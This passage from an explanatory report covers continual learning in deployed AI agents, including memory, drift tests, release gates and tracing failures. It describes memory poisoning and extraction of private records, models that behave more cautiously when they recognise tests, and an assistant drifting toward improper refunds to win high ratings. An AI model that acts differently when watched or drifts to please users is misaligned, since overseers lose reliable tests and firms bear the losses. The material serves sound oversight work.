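| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Plain history had the largest gain and the highest total score overall. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 matched its gain, and the margins of error were wide (9.1 points for plain history and 5.9 for Mem0). ACE's poor result is surprising because it did well in its designers' own tests. One difference is that this benchmark's environments change partway through, so a system must discard old lessons as well as collect new ones.

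Many of the failures came from how agents used their information. In his talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa describes an agent that lowered a sales forecast after feedback, found the new one too low, and returned to the original instead of trying something in between. Another agent had a notepad but dismissed relevant evidence because it wrongly concluded that the evidence belonged to a different study. *MemoryBench* (2025) tested memory systems on simulated user feedback and concluded that the systems were far from using that feedback effectively or efficiently.

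These results seem to conflict with Meta's routing experiment, where one shared history did much worse than separate clusters. The results probably differ because Meta mixed six unrelated kinds of task with bank conversations, while every history in Continual Learning Bench came from one series of related problems. Each series was also short, with only tens of problems. The support assistant would fill any context window within days, so it can't rely on plain history. The firm could still archive the full conversations and link each record to its source, so that staff can check the original if a summary proves misleading.

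### New lessons can displace old ones

Storing what an agent learns in a memory avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights, but the agent can still lose what it has learned. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of task groups. They compared three ways of learning with frozen weights. ReasoningBank retrieved the most similar record for each task. GEPA rewrote part of the standing instructions, and Meta-Harness could edit the instructions, the memory files and the agent's control software. The table gives averages over four series, in percentage points.

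| Method | Improvement on a group just after practising it | Loss on a group while learning others | Improvement over the starting agent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA learned the most and lost the most, because every task used the same instructions. In one series, it wrote seven sections of advice about databases, totaling 3,386 characters. When the tasks changed to operating software tools, it condensed this advice into one section of 1,034 characters. By the end of the series, it had lost a 4-point improvement on one of the databases. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar but faster collapse.

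Separate records prevented forgetting when the groups of tasks were very different. After practising science experiments, tool use and database queries, the ReasoningBank agent never retrieved a record from the wrong group and forgot nothing. But it failed when similar requests called for opposite actions. In one group of tool tasks, the user had left out a necessary detail and the agent had to ask for it. In the other, the user had supplied everything and asking a question counted against the agent. Practising the first group improved the agent's score on it by 12.5 points. After the agent practised the second group, only 4.5 points of that gain remained, because it retrieved a record from the second group in 52% of its attempts at tasks from the first.

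No similarity threshold could have fixed this, because requests were as similar across the two groups as within them. The support assistant faces the same problem when two customers ask for a refund in identical words, one 10 days after purchase and the other 45 days after. If the scope field included days since purchase, ordinary software could separate these cases before any similarity search.

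Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of accepting edits without checking them. Meta-Harness normally accepted an edit only if it improved the agent's score on test tasks, and in two of the series it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without this check, the losses on other groups rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points in one series and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the other. However, an agent that rejects most edits also learns less.

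### When a stored procedure goes out of date

Reusing a lesson saves work until the facts behind it change. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied memories that replace several steps of reasoning with one, such as a stored answer or a tested program. They first ask how reliable such a memory must be to be worth using. If fresh reasoning is correct with probability a and takes m steps, and an error costs as much as L steps, the memory is worthwhile when its reliability r satisfies

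r > a − (m − 1)/L

With a = 90%, m = 4 and L = 60, a memory is good enough if it is right more than 85% of the time. If an error is as bad as 1,000 extra steps (L = 1,000), the memory must be right more than 89.7% of the time, so there is little room for a less accurate shortcut when errors are serious.

The harder problem is noticing when a reliable memory has become unreliable. Many systems score a memory by counting its successes and failures with equal weight. Suppose a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25% after a policy change. In the next 100 uses, it succeeds about 75 times and fails about 25 times, so its score keeps rising even though it now fails five times as often.

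Zhou and colleagues weigh each outcome by how strongly it suggests a change. If a healthy memory fails with probability q₀ and an outdated one with probability q₁, a failure should count for

ln(q₁/q₀) / ln[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

successes. For 5% and 25%, this is about 7. The system keeps a suspicion score that rises by 7 after each failure and falls by 1 after each success, but never below zero. Over 100 uses, a healthy memory pushes the score down by about 60, while an outdated one pushes it up by about 100. The system retires the memory when the score crosses a threshold.

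The researchers tested this on questions about a database whose facts they changed during the test. Five language models used either the weighted score or simple vote counters modelled on ACE and an earlier system, ExpeL. When the changes were unannounced, the models gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers with the counters as with the weighted score. In a replay of 156 outdated memories, about half were still in use at the end with the counters, compared with 2% with the weighted score. When the researchers announced every change and the system discarded the affected memories, it gave no outdated answers. This suggests that a change to the refund policy should trigger a review of every record that depends on it, with failure counts as a backup for unannounced changes.

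It also helps to store a method instead of its result. In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, memories that held finished answers and never expired led to 1,290 outdated answers per 10,000 questions, compared with 95 for memories that held the steps for looking up the answer. The assistant's record should therefore contain an instruction to check the current refund policy instead of the number of days.

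Zhou and colleagues test each new memory in "shadow mode" before the system trusts it. The system answers as usual and scores the answer the memory would have led it to give. By their formula, it takes about 21 checked uses to distinguish a memory that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of trusting the worse one. If staff check a tenth of all uses, the test takes about 210 uses. A memory that comes up 100 times a day could pass in just over two days, but one that comes up once a week would take about four years, and the facts would probably change before then. The system should therefore trust a rarely used memory only if a person has approved it.

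Caution can also reduce accuracy. On real changes to Wikidata, which were mostly small, the simple counters were 3.5 points more accurate than the certified memories because the counters started using helpful memories sooner. The method needs an exact way to check answers, which exists for a database query but not for advice on calming an angry customer. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. AI assistants helped draft the proofs and AI referees checked them, so outside mathematicians should examine the theorems before anyone relies on them for safety.

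### Poisoning, leakage and spread between users

A customer could try to plant a false lesson, for instance by repeatedly claiming that the firm always refunds late requests. The first defence against such poisoning is to restrict who can write records. Customers can supply evidence for a record about their own account, but only staff or a trusted process can write one that affects other people. The second is to check provenance. The software can use the parent fields to trace where records came from and count ten records derived from one customer's messages as a single source. New records about money or security can also be quarantined until someone has reviewed them.

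The assistant can also leak one customer's information to another. Abbas and colleagues cite research in which outsiders extracted private records from an agent's memory just by interacting with it. Telling the model to keep secrets is a weak defence, because the model has already read the record. Having ordinary software enforce each record's scope before retrieval is stronger, because the model then never receives another customer's data. Storing less also helps, since a record about a fault in the backup product rarely needs the name of the person who reported it.

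Even an honest mistake can spread if all users share a memory. If a bad record applies to all 10,000 of the assistant's daily requests and staff take two days to find it, it may affect 20,000 requests. If new records first apply to only 1% of requests, it may affect 200 in the same time. The firm could widen a record's scope in stages, from one customer to one product and then to all products, and ask for new evidence at each stage.

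Few studies have measured how well these defences work. The best evidence still comes from Mao and colleagues, whose filter for saved skills removed most of the harm in later tasks on one agent program. Zhao and colleagues found that a record can be true, harmless and properly sourced and still make an agent less likely to refuse, and none of these defences addresses that problem. Limits on refunds and other serious actions therefore need to hold whatever the memory contains.

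### Text or weights?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can learn after deployment using readable memory alone, or whether their weights must also change.

Those who favour storing lessons as text argue that most jobs mainly require facts, preferences and procedures, which a capable model can use once it has read them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that written skills and context would be "plenty good enough". He added that developers release a better model every few months, so any firm that trains lessons into the weights must repeat the training or keep using an older model. A text file carries over to the next model. The policy analyst Dean Ball described coding agents that looked through his old projects, found a problem he had met two months earlier and planned around it. He considered this a form of learning on the job.

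The safety argument for storing memories as text is that people can read, correct and delete entries. Some safety researchers want future agents to resemble today's coding agents, which write their memories in plain language and take a visible action to save them. They also expect early choices to last, because once companies have built tools for sharing and debugging text memories, learning by updating the weights would have to work much better to justify a switch.

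Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that open-ended learning requires weight changes. He expects the most capable future systems to resemble the human brain more than today's language models do. In his account, most of the brain starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life, without separate phases for training and use. Notes help a person who can already understand them, but mastering a new field changes a person in ways that no notes would reproduce. If useful AI systems have to learn this way, fixed weights will eventually limit them.

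Asawa also prefers learning through weights. He suspects that researchers keep adding memory to finished models because so much has already gone into training them, and he would like to see models trained from the start to keep learning. His benchmark results can't yet show whether learning through weights works better, because they don't include any method that changes weights. Some evidence suggests that learning through text has limits. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had a language model improve another model's instructions based on its rewards. This kept every learned strategy readable but did not match reinforcement learning on the weights. But in the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, transcripts alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

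The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of work. Byrnes could be right about a system that has to develop a new science, and Mowshowitz about one that answers support questions or maintains software. In an informal Twitter poll, most respondents expected that the first AI able to take on an office job would learn through text files and retrieval.

A small survey of AI safety researchers in 2026 found little agreement about learning during deployment. The organisers published answers from nine people, not all of whom answered every question, and described the survey as low-effort. Five of seven thought continually learning agents would probably not be widespread within three years, but four of six thought the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would probably be such an agent. Eight of nine expected these agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven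 expected that reflection to change the goals significantly in early versions. Some commenters objected that the survey's definition seemed to require weight changes and so excluded a model that writes skills for itself.

One respondent also challenged the idea that text is easy to oversee, since people may not understand it and there may be too much to read. If the support assistant wrote one note per conversation and staff spent a minute on each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours a day, or a little over three if it wrote notes for only 2% of conversations. Even when the notes are readable, the system that uses them can be hard to follow. For example, a similarity search may pick notes for reasons nobody can see, or the model may use a note without mentioning it. I still think text is the better default for a product like the support assistant, because staff can at least sample the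 notes and search them for a known mistake, neither of which they can do with an adapter.

### When to move a lesson into the weights

A system can combine the two approaches by storing what it learns in memory first and moving only what proves stable into the weights. Abbas and colleagues recommend this order, with memory updated often and the weights updated less often and after more testing. The two-speed experiment by Tiwari and colleagues gives this some support, since their model stayed much closer to the base model when part of the learning was stored in written prompts.

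Consolidation has real benefits. The model no longer has to find and read the lesson each time, and the lesson can't lose its place to a similar-looking record. But staff give up the ability to remove it by deleting a line, and the lesson can affect requests that no retrieval would have matched. A firm should therefore have a reason to consolidate each lesson. For the support assistant, the decisions might look like this:

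| Lesson | Move it into an adapter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sync error" usually means a problem with the backup product | Yes, after months of checked use | Frequent, stable and easy to verify |
| The refund period is 30 days | No | The policy could change overnight |
| A certain customer prefers to write in Spanish | No | It concerns one person, who may ask the firm to delete it |
| A supervisor approved a refund on day 45 | No | It was an exception |
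| Customers rate refunds highly | No | It would train the assistant to please customers at the firm's expense |

Frequent use and high ratings are not enough to justify training on a lesson. The note about outages had both by the end of the month, so a rule based on either would have selected it. A better rule would require that the lesson came from several independent sources, stayed correct in checks against something other than customer ratings, and still held after at least one change in the product or its policies. The firm should also keep the original record after training and mark it with the adapter version that was trained on it. If the lesson later proves wrong, deleting the record will no longer be enough, but staff will know which adapter to examine.

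## How can an operator tell that an update has made the model less safe?

Knowing which adapter to examine helps only once staff suspect a problem, and in the refund example nobody suspected one for a month. To notice such a slow change in time, the firm has to compare each new version with an older one and decide beforehand what result will stop a release. Without a fixed rule, people can dismiss a bad sign when the other results look good, as happened before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

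### The release gate

A release gate is a series of checks that an update must pass before all users get it. The support assistant's nightly job would prepare a candidate version, which would then go through five stages.

An operator can start with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that staff rerun after every update. The suite might include refund requests with known right answers, requests the assistant must refuse, and a sample of ordinary questions. Because the tests stay the same, a lower score can't be due to harder questions. But the suite covers only failures that staff have thought of, and a pass is weaker evidence of safety if the update job can keep producing candidates until one passes. If each unsafe candidate has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

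Abbas and colleagues recommend also running every update through fresh tests, drawn from conditions unlike those in the regression suite. Staff should run the anchor version on the same tests, because otherwise they can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse candidate or harder tests.

The operator next tests the candidate on copied traffic, which is also called shadow testing. The software sends each real request to both the version in service and the candidate, but customers see only the answer from the version in service. The candidate must not write to the live memory or issue refunds. The test shows how the candidate handles real requests at no risk to customers. The comparison breaks down in longer conversations, because once the two versions have answered differently, the customer's next message replies to something the candidate never wrote.

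The firm then gives the candidate to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, and keeps each customer on one version throughout. This is the firm's first chance to see how people respond, for example whether they come back with the same complaint. If the results are still good, the firm releases the candidate to everyone and keeps measuring, because some failures are too rare to appear earlier.

At each of these stages, tests need to cover how the model reached its final answer as well as whether the answer is correct. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing release decisions on both an agent's success and its conduct, including any broken constraints and gaps in the record of its actions. An assistant that reached the right refund decision by reading another customer's file would pass a test that checked only the decision.

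### Measuring drift between versions

To compare two versions, staff need a number for how much has changed. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple one. Let gₜ(x) be the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, handing the case to a person or authorising an action. The drift between consecutive versions is

D(t, t+1) = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

If the versions choose different outcomes on 12 of 1,000 test requests, D is about 1.2%. D can show changes that don't appear in the totals. For example, if the candidate approves six refunds that the old version rejected and rejects six that the old version approved, the number of approvals stays the same, but staff now have 12 cases to read.

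D can be high because the update improved the model's responses. It can also stay low when the update introduces errors. If both versions answer a question about data deletion but the new answer is wrong, both outcomes are recorded as "answer" and D does not change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the correctness of the answers separately.

Randomness also affects D. If a version hands a request to a person 90% of the time, two runs of that version will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Staff should first compare the anchor with itself to learn how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

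### How many tests are enough?

If a candidate passes 300 refusal tests without a failure, staff can rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The assistant gets 200 high-stakes requests a day, so the candidate could still fail about twice a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

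It takes even more tests to show that one version is worse than another. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tests needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% requires an n of about 2,300. Running both versions on the same requests can reduce this number, because staff then need to review only the requests where the results differ.

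The table shows how long the support assistant would take to collect 2,300 requests from real use.

| Source | Requests a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic, all requests | 10,000 | Less than 1 |
| Copied traffic, high-stakes requests | 200 | 12 |
| Release to 1% of customers, all requests | 100 | 23 |
| Release to 1% of customers, high-stakes requests | 2 | 1,150 |

A nightly cycle is too fast, because the job will produce eleven more updates before customers have sent enough high-stakes requests to judge one. The firm could write many more high-stakes tests, update less often, or keep high-stakes requests away from any component that learns. A small release can still catch gross failures, but it can't rule out a doubling of rare errors.

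### Testing every night without constant false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 30 independent nightly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore the alarms altogether.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 30 nights, so that each night's comparison uses a significance level of about 0.17%. But telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate then takes about 4,700 tests per version, and staff have to fix the number of nights in advance.

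A sequential test lets staff check the results as often as they like. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents one that works like a series of bets. The software sends each new prompt to both the baseline and the current model, and another program scores the two answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test uses a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, to bet on how the next pair of scores will differ.

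In a simplified version, the software starts with a stake of 1 and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. The stake grows by 40% when the candidate gives an unsafe answer and the anchor a safe one, shrinks by 40% in the reverse case, and otherwise stays the same. If the two models are equally safe, gains and losses are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. A much worse candidate can trigger the alarm with nine gains and no losses, because 1.4⁹ is about 20.7.

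Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε by dividing the stake by e^ε after each prompt, so that a change smaller than ε doesn't raise the alarm. A developer who expects small side effects from fine-tuning could set a generous tolerance, while a regulator who has certified a model could set it to zero. The test needs only the models' answers, so outsiders can run it without access to the weights.

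The researchers tried the test on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning each to remove its safety training and saving ten versions along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model in almost 80% of trials, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. It raised a false alarm in less than 5% of trials when the model had not changed.

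These are good results, but the researchers damaged the models on purpose, and a nightly update would usually change a model much less. The test also covers only the behaviour that staff choose to score, so a toxicity test would miss a drift towards improper refunds. The guarantee should carry over to a model that changes every night, provided that the prompts are new and a false alarm is defined as an alarm raised while every version is within tolerance. But Richter and colleagues tested fixed pairs of models. In a long quiet period the stake can shrink, which would delay the alarm when something goes wrong.

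### Why the comparison must go back to the anchor

Suppose the assistant passes 99% of its refund tests and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. If staff compare each candidate with the previous night's version, they need about 7,700 tests of each version to detect the drop from 99% to 98.5%. With a smaller suite, most of the updates would pass this comparison. After 20 updates the pass rate would be 89%, even though no single comparison had looked alarming. Comparing the candidate with the anchor would reveal the ten-point drop with only about 100 tests of each version.

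Staff should therefore calculate D(0, t) as well as the drift between consecutive versions, which still helps them find the cause after an alarm. They should also set a limit on the total loss since the anchor. If they replace the anchor every month without full testing, losses can build up again from one anchor to the next.

Some differences from the anchor are intended. If the firm extends its refund period to 60 days, the anchor's old answers become wrong. Staff would update the refund rule in the anchor's instructions and the expected answers in the suite, then run both versions again. This requires a working copy of the anchor, which a firm that rents its base model could lose when the supplier withdraws the model.

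### A gate for robot updates

FailBank, a recent system, applies this rule to robots (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*). It updates models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In the simulated tasks, a robot arm must, for example, put an onion in a bowl without touching the bottles around it.

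While the robot works, a fixed safety module calculates a correction for each movement but does not apply it. Software adds the corrections that look useful, along with successful movements that needed none, to a bank of records. In each round, it trains a new LoRA adapter on the bank, starting from the original base model.

The software then tests the new adapter on records it kept out of training. The adapter passes if its error in predicting the recorded movements is at most 1.10 times the base model's and its first movement differs from the base model's by at most 0.05 on average. If the adapter fails, the software discards it, keeps the records and leaves the previous version in service. The table shows decisions from one part of the study.

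| Training records | Number | Error relative to base model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, safety module only watching | 3,657 | 0.972 | Accepted |
| First round, safety module correcting the robot | 5,099 | 1.137 | Rejected |
| Second round only | 2,878 | 1.111 | Rejected |
| Both rounds, reduced to the same number | 2,878 | 1.008 | Accepted |
| Both rounds in full | 6,535 | 1.007 | Accepted |

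The accepted updates raised the robots' success rate across ten tasks from 66.0% to 74.5% with one base model and from 47.5% to 54.4% with another. They also reduced the penalty score for unwanted contact by 36% and 24%, respectively.

The check itself is a limited test of safety because it measures how well the model predicts recorded movements, not how often the robot succeeds or hits a bottle. When the researchers turned the check off, the rejected second-round adapter did about as well on a hard task as an accepted one trained on the same number of records. An adapter they trained for much longer also exceeded the error limit, at 1.110, yet it succeeded on that task 55% of the time, compared with 36% for the standard version. In a separate run of five rounds, the prediction error was lowest in round four, when unwanted contact had started to rise again. The limit on movement never affected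 a decision, since no archived result exceeded 0.016.

Cui and colleagues say they did not tune these limits to task results, and they describe them as conservative guardrails. One of the two rejected adapters in the table was worse than the accepted version. Still, a gate should measure the harm it is meant to prevent where possible. For the support assistant, that means counting wrong refunds instead of measuring how well a candidate predicts old conversations.

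### What can old logs settle?

The firm already has months of logs, and testing a change against them would be cheaper and safer than testing it on customers. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a change's risk a firm can determine from such logs. In their main example, a second model gives a risk score to every command from a coding agent. A gate uses the score to allow the command, refuse it and let the agent try something else, or end the task.

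To assess a stricter gate, the software replays each logged task under the new rule. If the new gate would have made all the same decisions, the recorded result still applies. If it would have ended the task, the operator specifies how to count a stopped task, and the log records the harm done up to that point. If it would have refused a command and let the agent continue, the log has no record of what the agent would have done next. The researchers handle these cases by restoring a saved copy of the computer's state and running only the rest of the task.

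They tested two gates of this last kind with a log of 7,200 tasks. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if the evidence showed harm in at most 25% of tasks and success in at least 37%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the gate refused a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning the open cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
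| Harm, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Declined | Approved |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs and needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test, not counting the original log. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the task would have led to wrongly approving the first gate.

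The log's contents matter as much as its length. For a gate that ends tasks, the researchers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% when the log recorded the step at which harm occurred. The limit rose to 15.9% when the log recorded only whether harm had occurred, because the harm might have come before the gate ended the task.

Logs are much less useful for judging a new model. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, while the old one reproduced all of them. A nightly adapter might depart from the log less often than a new model would, but this is untested. Logs are therefore better suited to testing a change to the router's rules, which the assistant never reads, than a change to the assistant's weights, memory or instructions.

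The experiments also show why tests need a realistic starting state. In a live relay, where one agent continued work that another had begun, the harm rate was 11.5%. Testing the second agent in a clean workspace gave 17.8%, while starting it from the workspace the first agent had left gave about 11.8%. The clean test overstated the harm rate here, but it would make an assistant with a bad note in its memory look safer than it is. The agents were all honest, came from a single model family and worked in sandboxes, so the figures may not carry over to other systems.

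### Checks inside the model

Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny share of possible requests. An operator with access to the model's internal signals can also check whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour have changed.

Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are one tool for this. They rely on the finding that a character trait, such as flattery, corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal signals. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find the direction from a plain-language description of the trait. In outline, it prompts the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracts the average signals in the second case from those in the first. If v is the resulting direction and hₜ(x) the signals that version t produces for request x, the operator tracks

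sₜ = average of v · hₜ(x) over a fixed set of requests

A rise in sₜ − s₀ suggests that the model has moved towards the trait since the anchor. The support firm could define a trait such as "gives customers whatever they ask for" and check it after every update.

Developers can also add the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without shifting its weights towards the trait. They stop adding it when training ends.

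Andy Zou and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that directions found from contrasting examples could both monitor and steer honesty and harmfulness, as recounted in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026). Persona vectors could therefore plausibly warn an operator of a harmful update, but the operator would still have to measure how often they miss harmful updates and how often they flag harmless ones.

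An operator could track refusals in a similar way. Oxford AIGI gives a hypothetical example in which researchers have identified 50 internal features that produce a model's refusals. Software could check those features after every batch of updates, which would take far less work than testing thousands of prompts. The checks might also reveal a problem earlier, since a mechanism could weaken for some time before the model starts to fail its tests. The proposal has no measured results, and Oxford AIGI calls the lack of suitable methods a research gap.

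Engineers can also compare two versions without choosing a trait to measure. They run both on the same requests and measure how similar the internal signals are in each layer. Some measures compare which requests produce similar signals in each version, so they still work if individual signals have moved. The comparison shows that something has changed and roughly where, but not whether the model is less safe. For example, an assistant that has just learned the vocabulary of a new product may show a large but harmless change.

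A more basic problem with all these checks is that current methods for studying a model's internals assume the model stays fixed, but a feature can change its meaning as the model learns. A direction that represented refusal in the anchor might later respond only to certain phrases. The model might also keep the direction but stop using it to produce answers, so that the check passes even though refusals fail. Or the model might refuse just as reliably through a different mechanism, and the check would raise a false alarm.

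To reduce this risk, an operator could find the direction again in each new version and compare it with the old one. Staff could also suppress it in the new version. If refusals then disappeared, that would show the model still depends on it. Both steps take longer than reading off a number, and neither would reveal a danger that the old features never represented. Internal checks are therefore better used as an extra reason to stop an update than as a substitute for behavioural tests. Firms that rent a model through an interface usually can't run these checks.

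### Forecasting where a system is heading

An operator can't run a full set of tests on every user's version of a system with personal memories. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how the system changes as it learns instead. Before release, evaluators would run copies of the system in a sandbox and give each a long history of interactions over many sessions. They could script some histories, have simulated users react to the system's answers in others, and let the system choose its own next task in the rest. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning, test it, and then let it resume learning.

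The results would show which kinds of history make the system less safe, and how often. They would also provide training data for a monitor that estimates the probability that a particular user's assistant is about to become unsafe, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Each training example would contain the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed and its test results afterwards. Eric Bigelow and colleagues did an earlier, simpler version of this for learning within a single session, using a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as examples accumulated in its context.

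Running an agent in a sandbox for many rounds could catch failures that a test at a single point misses. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent, for example, would have passed a test at round 50, just before its behaviour collapsed. A sandbox run of 60 rounds or more could have revealed the danger, if the simulated customers also rated refunds highly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could make the idea unworkable. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. Suppose two copies of the assistant have failure rates 0.1 percentage points apart, and the gap doubles every three nights. After 20 nights, the gap is about 10 points. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would keep a forecast reliable for only about ten more nights.

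The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several end states (attractors). In a system with memory, stored notes influence which experiences the system has next and which notes it retrieves, so an early habit can reinforce itself. Every history tested in the sandbox might lead to good behaviour while a rare one in real use leads to bad behaviour. If 1% of histories end badly, evaluators need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. For the support assistant, simulating 300 histories of a month each at full traffic would take 90 million requests.

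Both obstacles are easier to confirm than to rule out. One pair of diverging copies is enough to prove that a system is sensitive, but it could still be sensitive even if every pair tested stayed similar. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer no measurements and treat the severity of the problem as an open empirical question. They suggest that developers design systems whose paths are easier to predict. For example, an update rule could make copies with slightly different histories grow more alike over time, or the system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable. They argue that filtering a system's output doesn't make these measures unnecessary, because filters may miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late.

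The closest measured result so far is for text files, not whole systems. Leshin and colleagues scored edits to an agent's skill files by whether they made the agent more likely to seek sensitive data. Their software embeds the file before and after an edit, takes the difference between the two embeddings, and scales it to a standard length. A simple regression trained on labelled edits then scores the difference, with a positive score meaning more data-seeking.

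The researchers wrote 68 edits to 63 public skills, each clearly increasing or reducing the trait. On edits left out of training, the score had the right sign for 62 of the 68 (91.2%). Its ranking of the edits by severity agreed fairly well with the labels (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). All six mistakes had scores close to zero. Rules that searched for suspicious words got 63.2% right, and GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. The scoring method is simpler than GPT-5.4, runs fast, and always gives the same edit the same score.

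Detecting harmful edits would be harder in real use, because most edits have nothing to do with sensitive data. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 edits are harmful, and the method misjudges 8.8% of the harmful edits and 8.8% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful edits and 87 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged edits would be harmful. Staff could raise the threshold, but they would then miss milder cases. Scaling every difference to the same length also discards the size of the edit, so one added sentence can score as high as a complete rewrite.

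Despite its title, the paper measures changes in text, not in behaviour. This is a serious limitation because, in the memory experiments described earlier, harmless lessons made agents more willing to carry out harmful tasks. A score for data-seeking language would probably have rated those lessons as safe. The method could help staff decide which edits to read first, but they would still have to test the agent.

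### When the system recognises or learns from its tests

A learning system could change in ways that make the tests less reliable. Oxford AIGI suggests that it might come to associate formal, systematic questions with safety testing and respond to them more cautiously. It could then keep behaving well in tests while behaving worse with customers.

Some evidence suggests that agents respond to signs of oversight. In one sandbox experiment, Zhao, Xu and colleagues told the agent in its prompt that a gate was checking its commands. It gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than they had predicted from the logs of agents that weren't told this. The agent hadn't learned to spot a test by itself, but the result shows that a cue can change behaviour enough to make a forecast wrong.

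Learning from the tests is the easier problem to prevent. Staff can run them on a copy of the system, with learning switched off as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox, and delete the copy afterwards. They also have to keep test conversations out of the logs that supply the nightly training data. They should reserve some tests for the full test of each new anchor, because tests become less reliable when their scores are used for months to choose updates.

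To make tests harder for the assistant to recognise, staff can build them from real requests with the personal details changed, and mix them into the copied traffic. They can also compare the assistant's results on the regression suite with its results on similar customer requests. If it turns down 99% of improper refunds in the suite but only 94% in copied traffic, staff should base the release decision on the 94%.

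## How can a failure be traced to its cause?

When an alarm goes off at the release gate, staff know that the system has changed but not which part changed it. Suppose that after 32 nightly updates, the support assistant refunds a customer on day 52. The customer uses the invoicing product, which had no outage, and no supervisor approved an exception. Almost any part of the system could have caused the refund.

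| Suspect | How it could have led to the refund | What staff can try in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The supplier changed the model but kept its name | The model as it was at release |
| Adapter | It trained on highly rated refunds | The anchor's adapter |
| Router | It picked the wrong product's adapter | The anchor's router |
| Memory record | The note about outages was in the prompt | The memory without the note |
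| Instruction | A staff edit made the refund rule unclear | The anchor's instructions |
| Tool | The order system returned the wrong purchase date | The right date |
| Outside document | A forwarded email said a refund was due | The request without the email |

Several of these can be true at once. In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn that sorting incidents by component can break up a single chain of events. Here, the note may have led to refunds, the refunds to high ratings, and the ratings to a changed adapter. Staff can test whether a component caused the refund by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. If the refund becomes less likely, that component counts as a cause.

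### What the log has to record

Staff have to rerun the case to test a replacement, so the log must include the exact text the model received, the version of every component and retrieved record, the time, and each tool call with its reply. Staff also need a sandbox copy of the order system, because an altered assistant may make calls that have no logged reply.

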